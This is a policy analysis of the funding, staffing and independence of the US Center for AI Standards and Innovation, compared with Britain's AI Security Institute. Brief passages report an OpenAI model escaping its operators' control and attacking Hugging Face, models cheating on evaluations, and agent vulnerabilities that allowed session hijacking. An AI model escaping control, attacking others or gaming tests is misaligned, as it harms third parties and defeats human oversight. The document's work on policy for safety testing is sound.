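| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 |
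| Management, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | about $32 |
| Total | $84 |

IFP estimates that the Center could do a limited version of this work for $26 million, but would have to drop many secondary tasks. It would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies or help industry prepare for AI incidents.

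These figures are useful for comparing tasks but are less reliable as a total. IFP based its staffing numbers on interviews with evaluation organizations and comparisons with AISI and similar bodies, and it wants the Center to grow. It also noted that the Action Plan describes what agencies "should" do but does not bind them. The Center can therefore legally postpone some tasks. Still, IFP's limited version costs more than twice the Center's base, so $11 million would cover everything the administration has asked for only if the estimate were far too high.

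IFP counts $15 million in current funding because it includes half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund spread over FY2025 and FY2026. Even that total is $11 million less than the limited version would cost.

The administration has given the mismatch some attention. At a hearing in January 2026, Kratsios called AI research a critical priority that the administration continued to fund, according to Government Executive (2026), and the FY2027 request followed in April. But new work keeps coming before the funding for it, including Congress's instruction to evaluate American and Chinese AI and the October guidance on agents that escape their operators' controls.

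Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the voluntary framework for frontier developers, may relieve the Center of some cyber testing by giving the classified benchmarks to national security officials. It also sets a tight schedule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, developers of covered models give the government access for up to 30 days before first releasing them to trusted partners.

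Thirty days is enough to run a test that already exists. Twelve attempts, at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours each, would take about 21 days one after another, or about two days if evaluators ran them at once on 12 copies of the range. Thirty days is not nearly enough to build a new range, hire a specialist or get someone a security clearance. An office that wants to use the window must have its staff and test environments ready beforehand and keep paying for them between releases.

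Developers now release models frequently. Between May and December 2026, AISI published results for four successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies were also releasing models in that period, and AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in cyber ability by only four to seven months. Without its proposed funding increase, NIST planned to publish a total of four evaluation reports across all developers in FY2027.

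The Center has published at least six model evaluations. For two of them, it worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before or around the models' release. The other four covered Chinese models: DeepSeek's models in September 2025, DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Kimi K3 evaluation was also joint with the British institute.

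The Center does more testing than this record shows, because it also evaluates models without publishing the results. Transformer's sources said in July that the testing was continuing as before, and that the Center appeared to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company took it offline. Transformer reports that the administration halted publication in June, but the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out slightly later, so the halt may have taken effect gradually or allowed exceptions. Since the halt, outsiders have had no reliable way to count the evaluations the Center's money pays for.

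## Whether a larger budget would produce more and better testing

Nobody outside the government can now count the Center's tests, so the case for a larger budget has to rest on the Center's earlier record, a comparison with Britain, and argument. The argument has four premises:

- A shortage of money is what limits the Center's testing.
- The Center could turn more money into staff, test environments and computing.
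- The federal government should do this testing itself, and should do it at the Center.
- Someone would use the results.

If any of these is false, extra money will buy less than its supporters expect.

### Who is asking for more

Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the Center needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he cited a recent attack by an AI model as a sign of how urgent the Center's work had become. OpenAI had disclosed the day before a House hearing in July 2026 that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. Obernolte also sponsors the main bill to make the Center permanent, so he has a political stake in its growth.

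At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios agreed that the Center needs resources to recruit testers. The administration had already requested about $27 million for the Center, so he was defending its existing position.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support, according to ABC News. The company would lose some control, since skilled federal testers might find faults that its own staff had missed. But it would gain an official assessment to show customers and an argument against separate testing rules in each state.

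The broadest appeal came in April 2026, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organizations sent the House a letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (ARI, 2026). They asked for an increase without naming an amount. They argued that NIST is impartial and experienced in measurement, and that the government needs good tests and standards before it can govern AI effectively. The signatories included think tanks, AI safety groups, universities, a software trade association and companies such as Workday. Some of them could benefit directly, because universities compete for NIST's grants and software companies sell more AI if customers trust it.

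IFP, which signed the letter, has made the most detailed case. It argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught the government unprepared for models that can carry out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank executives. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it. More testing might have given officials earlier warning, but a bigger budget for the Center would not have given another agency access to the model.

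IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to it as Britain does. This is a weak guide to how much the United States needs to spend, because a simulated network for testing hacking skills costs about the same to build in a large country as in a small one, and both countries are testing the same models.

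### What Britain gets for its money

AISI is the best available evidence on whether more money leads to more testing, because it does similar work with a far larger budget. Britain's science and technology department budgeted £66 million for AISI in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025).

£60 million is about $81 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is eight times the Center's $10 million set-aside, the same ratio ABC News uses. Transformer gives a ratio of almost six because it counts about $15 million for the Center, including half of a federal loan.

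The gap is about to widen. In October 2026, the British government promised AISI another £120 million, without saying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28, AISI will have £100 million a year in total, or about $134 million.

AISI has used its money to hire on government pay, and it now has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in an earlier description of itself. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that everyone below AISI's senior leaders earns at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), nearly the same as the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. AISI still finds it hard to recruit, but many of its staff have given up multimillion-dollar pay packages.

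A low pay ceiling therefore doesn't by itself prevent a government from building a large testing team. It may still hurt the Center more than it hurts AISI, since the Center recruits in San Francisco, where the leading AI companies compete hardest for the same people. NIST also budgeted most of the Center's proposed new posts well below the ceiling.

AISI published more than the Center in 2025 and 2026, on a wider range of subjects. Besides its cyber ranges and its results for four OpenAI models, it produced a study of how chatbots can change people's political opinions and a report on trends in frontier AI. It also gives other researchers free evaluation software. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects on AI alignment, research into making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI and its partners had raised £27 million for that program, more than three times the Center's yearly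 base.

Some of this spending does not go to testing, so the ratio between the two budgets overstates the difference in testing capacity. The staff ratio is just over three to one.

The most direct comparison of results comes from the safety documents that companies publish with new models. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that the Center had discovered. These documents include only what the companies chose to publish, and the Center may have reported its findings privately. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star.

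Even if AISI does much more and better testing, its budget is only one possible reason:

- **Computing.** AISI has priority access to British public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which is separate from its £66 million. An American center with the same budget would have to rent or buy much of what AISI gets this way.
- **Hiring.** AISI's founders designed it to work like a startup inside government. The Center recruits only American citizens and has had to work around a federal hiring freeze.
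- **Political backing.** AISI's chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI also lists long-term funding commitments among its advantages, whereas the Center depends on a yearly vote.
- **Access to models.** Companies let AISI test models before release, and AISI says they give it privileged access to how they develop them. The Star reports that this does not extend to information about how they train their top models.

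These advantages probably reinforce one another. Companies may cooperate with AISI because its staff find serious faults, and AISI could hire those staff because it had money early. The British case is good evidence that a government can build a large testing office, but it can't show how much of AISI's success the Center would reproduce if Congress multiplied its budget and changed nothing else.

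### Three years on the same set-aside

The Center's history is a second check, because its basic funding hardly changed while its work changed a great deal. FedScoop reports funding of $10 million in each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026. The table adds half of the $10 million federal loan to each of the last two years, as IFP does. It lists each known evaluation under the fiscal year in which the Center published it.

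| Fiscal year | Basic funding | Funding with the loan | Known published model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $10 million | none |
| 2025 | $10 million | about $15 million | 3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, DeepSeek) |
| 2026 | $10 million | about $15 million | 3 (DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3) |

The rise after FY2024 is partly the ordinary progress of a new office, which did not get its first appropriation until March 2024. The loan may also explain some of the rise, since it increased the Center's funding by about half. The record therefore doesn't rule out that funding matters.

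But money can't explain why the Center's published work moved from American models to Chinese ones after the first two evaluations. Lutnick's instruction to assess adversaries' systems is a likelier reason. Money also can't explain why the Center stopped publishing, since Congress had not cut the funding.

NIST's accounts also suggest that money was not always the tightest limit. In FY2025, NIST left more AI money uncommitted than the Center's whole set-aside. The Center may have run short while other offices had money left, but unspent money alongside unfilled positions is what one would expect if hiring rules were holding the work back.

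A shortage of money probably harms the quality of tests more than their number. Tests run on a small computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is, so AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). One long run costs little, but evaluators have to repeat it across many models, tasks and settings. They also need a test hard enough to justify a long run. An office with six teams and about two dozen people can't spend five months building such a test in every field.

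NIST's targets for published evaluation reports, with and without the President's $16 million increase, offer a rough price for additional output.

| Year | Additional reports | Cost of the increase per additional report |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | $4.0 million |
| 2029 | 7 | $2.3 million |

The fall in cost makes sense because new staff need time to start work and can then reuse the tests they build. Without the increase, NIST planned to publish five reports on its $11 million base, or $2.2 million each. By 2029 each extra report would cost about the same, so NIST expected output to grow roughly in proportion to funding.

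These are targets in a budget request, though, and NIST had reason to make the increase look productive. Over FY2025 and FY2026 the Center had about $30 million and published at least six model evaluations, which is at most $5 million per evaluation. That figure overstates what the evaluations cost, since the money also paid for standards work and unpublished tests. But the targets leave out the same kinds of work, so to meet them the Center would have to produce about twice as many evaluations per dollar as its published record shows.

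### Private auditors, the NSA and the national laboratories

Someone who accepts that more testing is worthwhile might still object to paying the Center for it. Private auditors can offer market salaries, hire foreign researchers and expand when companies release more models, all without waiting for Congress. The government could set the rules, license competing auditors and check a sample of their work.

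The administration is considering something similar. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October 2026 that independent auditors could report security findings to companies' boards. MeriTalk reports that he wanted government officials to still be able to verify and enforce compliance.

Auditors paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities before 2008. They would also struggle to test for some of the gravest dangers, because the government classifies much of what it knows about weapons. Private auditing might reduce the number of routine tests the Center runs, but officials would then need technical staff of their own to judge the quality of the audits.

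Leaving tests of general ability, such as coding or mathematics, to private testers is easier to justify. IFP budgets few staff for these tests and acknowledges that industry already excels at them. It expects that research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack could use many more people before further hiring adds little.

For national security tests, the main alternatives to the Center are other federal agencies. The NSA has expert hackers, cleared staff and secret intelligence about real attackers. The Department of Energy has national security resources and, according to Transformer, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Center's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. On this view, Congress would waste money duplicating those agencies' resources at NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the Center to the Energy, War or State Department,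 partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

This is a good reason to share the work, but not to hand all of it over. The Federation of American Scientists points out that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. A classified test is also of little use to a hospital, a state agency or a small software company.

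The federally funded research centers that the federation proposes as outside assessors would also be independent of AI developers. Their agreements with the agencies that sponsor them restrict other work, so they don't rely on developers for income. The federation concedes that another assessor would take extra time and resources, which is a drawback when the government has at most 30 days with a model. If the Center used these assessors, it would need money for contracts and enough experts to supervise the work, but less money for secure rooms of its own.

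IFP already expects the Center to share the work of developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which would reduce the number of specialists the Center has to hire.

### The worry about a regulator

Critics of a larger Center can also argue that voluntary testing may become mandatory in practice. If most large developers submit their models, customers and insurers may start to distrust any company that refuses. Small companies would have a harder time than large ones sparing staff for the tests and paying any fees. Even Obernolte, a supporter, expects the Center's evaluations to help create a "regulatory toolbox," according to MeriTalk.

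Developers also have a recent reason to be wary of giving the Center unreleased models. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the Center, imposed export controls that blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

But a bigger budget does not create any of these powers. The Commerce Department already had them when the Center had $10 million, and most of the bills to establish the Center would not add any. The objection is much stronger against the framework draft, which would combine $100 million a year with power over private auditors. Congress could provide the money without granting that power.

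Kratsios's preference for standards over testing raises a different objection, which is that a well-designed measurement method can stay useful for years, while a finding about one model may be out of date within months. Companies also respect NIST for helping them agree on methods, and they might trust it less if it regularly criticized their products.

Nobody yet knows how to test advanced AI systems well enough to write a lasting standard without a lot of practice. By running its own tests, AISI learned how much results depend on the computing budget and how often models cheat, and any useful standard would have to address both. The Center could spend less on repeated testing once methods settle, but it can't sensibly skip the testing now.

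### Whether anyone would act on the results

The Center's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the government's most important decisions about AI models in 2026. Transformer reports that the administration blocked Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, after a struggle among the President's advisers, officials and business leaders. Neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to the Center, and hiring 34 more people would not have changed that.

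AISI has no regulatory power either, yet Transformer found that it has more influence across its government. It contributes to British regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre. An institute can therefore have influence without legal authority, but AISI's close ties with the Prime Minister's office and the intelligence agencies probably matter as much as its budget.

Test results can be useful even if they do not affect a President's decision. They can help a developer fix a fault before release, a federal agency decide not to buy a model, or the Center improve its guidance. These uses do not require a public report, so they could continue despite the halt in publication. The public would benefit less, since other researchers could not check the Center's methods and users could not compare models.

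### What each amount could buy

The following figures are estimates, not official plans. For staff, the lower number uses NIST's average of about $683,000 per full-time equivalent across its AI program. The higher number starts from IFP's $350,000 per employee and adds its allowances for other overhead, contracts and computing:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

The number of reports comes from NIST's targets for 2027 and 2029, adjusted in proportion to the budget. It includes reports that the Center might deliver privately.

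| Yearly budget | Estimated staff | Estimated reports a year | What the money could plausibly buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 15–22 | 4–5 | Tests of a few models, mostly with existing benchmarks, and some guidance |
| $20 million | 29–44 | 6–9 | Deeper tests of more models, with one or two new test environments a year |
| $28 million | 41–62 | 8–12 | Basic tests of most major new models for the gravest risks, and a small standards team |
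| $100 million | 146–220 | no sound basis for an estimate | New test environments in every field, studies with human participants, and all the tasks in the AI Action Plan |

At $10 million, the Center would have to postpone some of its assigned work. It had more than two dozen employees in early 2025, slightly above the estimated range, but the loan was helping to pay for its work then.

The $20 million in Obernolte's bill is, according to Transformer's sources, the most that House procedure allowed the committee to authorize, rather than an estimate of what the Center needs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that sum to let the Center continue its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more." The estimates are slightly more favorable because an office with $10 million spends much of it on managers, support staff and keeping up with new releases,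 so more of the next $10 million could go toward building tests.

The $28 million level is close to IFP's $26 million for a limited version of the Center. The actual request is about $27 million, which would pay for one or two fewer people. IFP thinks an office of this size could check new models for hacking and weapons-related abilities, hidden backdoors and Chinese government propaganda. It could also send a small team to international standards bodies and hold two meetings a year with outside experts. It would not have enough people to help run a national system for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks. Of the four amounts, this one has the clearest plan, with named positions and output targets.

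A budget of $100 million would exceed AISI's planned £60 million a year and would be $16 million more than IFP's estimate for the full list of tasks, but the Center could not spend that much on its own testing right away. If it started with 25 people and added 34 a year without losing any, it would need more than three and a half years to reach even the lower staff estimate of 146, and the framework's provisions would expire after three years.

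## Money and help from companies, other agencies and fees

The Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, shortly before it stopped publishing results, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. About a tenth of them were public. Dividing the Center's roughly $30 million for FY2025 and FY2026 by 40 gives $750,000 per evaluation, compared with $5 million when counting only its published work. NIST has not defined what it counts as an evaluation, and some may have been brief.

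For this work, AI developers gave the Center models, other agencies lent it experts, and a federal technology fund gave it $10 million.

### What an agency may accept

Congress controls agencies largely through their funding, so an agency may not add to its appropriation from other sources unless a law permits it. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849, officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury, and their agency can't spend it without an appropriation. Other laws bar agencies from accepting most volunteer work and make it a crime for a company to supplement a federal employee's salary. OpenAI, for example, couldn't solve the Center's pay problem by adding $100,000 to an evaluator's salary.

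Congress has made exceptions for joint research, paid services, gifts and work that one agency does for another.

### Agreements with AI developers

The Center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the government and industry. In May 2026 the Center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

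The companies' most valuable contribution is access to their models. NIST reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which let evaluators measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Customers can't buy these versions. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although the Center's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations.

The companies also benefit from testing. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called it essential to building "trust and confidence" in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Testing can also find faults before attackers do. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the Center had found two weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one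 business day.

NIST announces these agreements but does not publish their text, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies also provide free computing or staff, or whether they can delay a report. The law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), a common form of partnership between federal laboratories and companies, gives some idea of what the agreements might allow. Under a CRADA, the company and the laboratory may give each other staff, equipment and services, but only the company may give money. The laboratory must keep the company's trade secrets confidential, and it may withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years.

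Of these contributions, the Center could most easily do without free computing. Even a long hacking test costs little to run, so the Center could pay for it and owe the developer nothing. Engineers lent by a developer are more useful because they know how to get the best performance from their model, but they also learn how the test works. The company could then train its next model to pass the test.

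A right to approve the report would give a company the most influence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. A company can reasonably check a draft for trade secrets or details that would help attackers. But if it can also block conclusions, readers can't know whether a favorable report means the model did well.

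There is no direct evidence that a developer has blocked one of the Center's reports. The Center has shifted to publishing results only for Chinese models. That would make sense if American companies could veto publication, but Lutnick's instruction to assess adversaries' systems explains it equally well. Publishing the agreements, with trade secrets removed, would help settle the question.

### A chemistry test from Scale AI

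Companies can also build the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells AI data and testing services, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a CRADA it had announced with the Center in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

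Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

A laboratory can't pay its partner under a CRADA, so the Center got this work from Scale without paying for it. If each question took experts five hours to write and review, the whole set took 3,000 hours. At IFP's estimate of what the Center's technical staff cost, that much work would cost about $500,000, or 5% of the Center's yearly set-aside. Few of the Center's proposed new positions would add expertise in this field.

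The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Both choices make the test more trustworthy. But the test also advertises what Scale sells. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields.

Scale's ties to AI developers create a more serious conflict of interest, because Scale holds the questions to a government safety test. It has long sold training data to developers, and in 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in it. Nothing suggests that Scale has misused the questions, but the Center would be safer if it kept a second set that no company had seen.

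Paying a contractor would give the Center more control than a CRADA does, but the Center has little money to spare. Federal contracting rules require agencies to look for conflicts of interest before they award a contract, and the Center could specify who owns the test and who may see it. A CRADA is not a procurement contract, so those rules don't automatically apply, and the Center has to negotiate any such protections itself.

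### Experts and facilities from other agencies

The Center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government who work on AI and national security. NIST reports that taskforce members regularly give feedback and that evaluators from other agencies may take part in tests. The Center can therefore draw on nuclear or intelligence specialists it could not afford to employ full-time.

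An agency generally can't lend its staff for free, because it would be spending its appropriation on another agency's work. In 1985 the Comptroller General ruled that unpaid loans of staff are generally improper unless the work also serves the lending agency's own purposes or has a negligible effect on its budget. Lending an NSA hacker to help the Center test a model for cyberattacks would probably meet the first condition, but lending an accountant to manage the Center's contracts probably would not.

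Otherwise the Center must pay. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one agency order services from another and reimburse it for the cost. The Center could rent time on an Energy Department supercomputer or in a secure laboratory this way. It would save the cost of building its own facilities, but it would still need money in its budget, and the agency that owns the facility might put its own projects first.

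The same law lets agencies buy services from NIST. The Treasury, for example, could pay the Center to test whether a model can break into banks' computer systems. In FY2025 NIST did $113.0 million of work for federal agencies, including $40.3 million for the Defense Department, $15.5 million for Homeland Security and $2.1 million for Energy. NIST does not list the Center's share separately.

Income of this kind could pay for several more evaluators, but the sponsor would choose what they studied. An office that depended on defense customers might become very good at testing cyberweapons but neglect hospitals and small companies that have no budget for AI testing. It might also have to keep more of its results secret. This dependence could distort the Center's priorities, but it wouldn't make the Center more lenient toward AI developers.

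### Where the $4.3 million went

NIST's FY2027 budget request lists a transfer of $4.3 million from the General Services Administration (GSA) in FY2025 "for IT modernization". The money almost certainly went to the Center, though the label doesn't mention it.

GSA runs the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems. In July 2024 the fund awarded $10 million to help the AI Safety Institute grow, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The fund releases money as projects meet their milestones, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024).

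NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists an earlier GSA transfer, also for IT modernization, of $5.7 million in FY2024. The two transfers add up to exactly the award:

$5.7 million + $4.3 million = $10.0 million

OMB's records confirm the connection between the Technology Modernization Fund and NIST. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, from a website that publishes OMB's decisions on releasing money, shows a line for the fund in NIST's laboratory account. OMB raised the amount on that line from $5.7 million to $10 million during FY2025. The fund's *Our investments* lists only one unclassified project at NIST, and that project is on AI evaluation.

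The records also give a rough idea of when the Center spent the money:

| Date | Received so far | Spent or committed so far | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of FY2024 | $5.7 million | none | $5.7 million |
| End of FY2025 | $10.0 million | about $4.8 million | about $5.2 million |
| Latest project page, undated | $10.0 million | $6.2 million | $3.8 million |

The figure for the end of FY2025 comes from the $5.2 million that, according to OpenOMB, OMB made available from the fund for FY2026. IFP's assumption that the loan added about $5 million a year is therefore roughly right for FY2025 but may be too high for FY2026.

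The Technology Modernization Fund expects repayment from NIST, and *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, published by the fund, lists 20% of the expected amount as repaid without giving the total. The award used money from the 2021 pandemic relief law, and the fund has let some agencies repay only part of such awards. If NIST has to return the full $10 million, it still owes $8 million, which is most of a year's set-aside for the Center.

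This money was useful to a new office. It came from a board of federal technology officials with no stake in any model's results, and its stated purpose was to help agencies adopt AI safely. But it was a single award, so it can't pay for permanent staff once the Center has spent it.

### The MITRE centers

In December 2025 NIST announced another $20 million for AI. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the money is for two new centers run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, so it doesn't add to the Center's budget. One of the MITRE centers aims to raise productivity in American manufacturing, and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST said it also planned to put up to $70 million over five years into a manufacturing institute, with at least as much coming from nonfederal sources.

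The MITRE centers, which are separate from the Center, develop AI tools and help industry use them. In August 2026 NIST assigned them two of its projects under the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up science with AI (NIST, 2026). Counting their $20 million as money for testing frontier models would make the Center's set-aside look three times as large as it is.

### The 2023 dispute over outside research

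The Center's first funding controversy was over grants NIST planned to make. On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, NIST staff told House Science Committee aides that the agency planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. A spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said there had been no apparent competition or public notice, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. Lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST didn't mention the plans at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

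One of the expected partners was the RAND Corporation, a research organization. It had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor was Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics worried that a few wealthy donors with strong views on AI would shape federal policy through the groups they funded.

On December 14 Lucas, Zoe Lofgren (the committee's senior Democrat) and four other members wrote to NIST's director. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports their warning that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not faced criticism from subject experts. They feared that NIST would pay for work that used invalid tests, failed to reduce risks or stayed secret. Their footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic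 peer review. They asked NIST to explain how it would award grants.

The members, including Jay Obernolte, now the Center's leading advocate in the House, supported the new institute and did not accuse RAND of misconduct. Their concern still matters because nearly $4 million of the Center's proposed increase would go to research contracts and grants. Few groups know how to test frontier models, and many of those depend on AI companies or a small number of donors. Open competition and published methods would let other researchers check the work, but would not remove these ties.

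### Gifts and a foundation

The Secretary of Commerce may accept gifts that help the department's work, so a donor could legally support the Center. Members of both parties have also proposed a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST, like the ones that support the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It could pay for fellowships or equipment much faster than Congress can.

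Routing donations through a foundation doesn't necessarily prevent donors from influencing research. In 2018 NIH ended a $100 million trial of the health effects of moderate drinking. Five large alcohol companies had pledged about $68 million of the cost through NIH's foundation. An internal review found that NIH staff had sought the companies' support and that the trial's design seemed likely to show benefits and miss harms. If AI companies paid for the Center's research through a foundation, they could also influence it, by funding only the questions on which they expected to do well. Unconditional donations from people and organizations that don't own AI companies would be much safer.

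### Drug-review fees as a precedent

The companies could also pay directly for testing. NIST already charges for its services. In FY2025 it did $6.5 million of calibration and testing work and supplied $23.5 million in reference materials, which are samples with precisely measured properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. The June framework draft would let the Center charge auditors and the largest AI developers.

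The best-studied example of such fees is at the FDA. Congress first authorized them in 1992, when companies complained that new drugs waited years for a decision. Every five years the FDA negotiates with the industry over how much companies will pay in total and how fast the agency will work, and Congress then writes the fees into law. In FY2026 a company paid $4.68 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug, and about $442,000 a year for each approved product.

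The fees increased the FDA's capacity to review drugs. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2002 that the FDA's drug review staff had grown from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300. The median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months to 14. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

It is harder to establish whether the fees made the agency too friendly to drug companies. The audit office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1% to 3.5%, a difference of very few drugs. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000.

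The FDA accepted review deadlines in return for industry fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need serious new warnings, though FDA economists disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines rather than the fees themselves, since every applicant paid the fee. The industry also helps negotiate the agency's goals every five years, which gives it a regular opportunity to ask for faster reviews.

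Fees would be riskier for the Center than for the FDA, because an AI developer could respond to a harsh review by withdrawing, while a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its product. If the five companies with agreements split the cost of the $16 million increase equally, each would pay $3.2 million. Before writing a report, the Center's managers would know that if the company disliked its results and withdrew, the Center would lose a fifth of its fee income, enough to support about seven employees.

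Congress could avoid most of this problem by requiring every developer above a certain size to pay the fee, whether or not it submits a model. Those developers would then save nothing by withdrawing. Congress could also set the amount in law, without a negotiation over speed.

Fees would not entirely free the Center from Congress's yearly funding vote either. The FDA can collect fees only to the extent that appropriations acts allow, and only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a minimum. During the 2025 shutdown, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee.

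### Funding outside the yearly vote

Congress can go further and give an agency a permanent source of money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a limit set by law. Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation made by law.

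In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, seven to two, in CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The Constitution doesn't require Congress to vote on the amount each year. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the bureau's arrangement weakened Congress's control over public money.

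Congress could therefore fund the Center permanently from developers' fees or another public source. But it would have to pass a law naming the source and purpose of the money, because the ruling gives NIST no power to raise money on its own.

Permanent funding would spare the Center the stopgap funding and late spending plans that now slow its work, but Congress could still cut the money. In 2025 it lowered the CFPB's funding limit from 12% to 6.5% of a base tied to the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses. Few members are likely to support permanent funding for an office that still has no founding statute.

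### When help gives a company influence

Outside help adds to the Center's capacity at little risk when the provider has no stake in the result, as with the modernization fund or a loan of nuclear experts. Help from a company being tested can also be safe if the company can't choose the test, see the questions, block the report or withdraw its support after a bad result. A compulsory fee set by law could meet these conditions, unlike a voluntary payment, which the company could always stop.

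The help the Center most needs, access to unreleased models, fails the last condition. With the President's requested increase, the Center could pay for its own tokens, commission its own chemistry questions and refuse gifts. But it would still have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for a model before release, and either company could refuse after a critical report. Congress could remove that leverage by requiring developers above a certain size to provide access, but the Center's supporters in both parties have so far promoted the Center as a voluntary partner for industry.

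## Independence from the White House and from Congress

Developers can refuse to give the Center a model, and the officials above the Center can decide what it does with the models it receives and whether anyone outside the government learns the results. Between April and November 2026, the Center lost two directors, stopped publishing most of its test results and came under closer White House supervision. Congress did not change the Center's budget in that time.

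The Center has little legal independence. Its director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the President, and any of them can give the Center an order without a new law. Congress is outside this chain and works through appropriations, statutes and questions. Together, Congress and these officials can influence the Center through money, appointment (choosing and dismissing the director) and command (giving an order).

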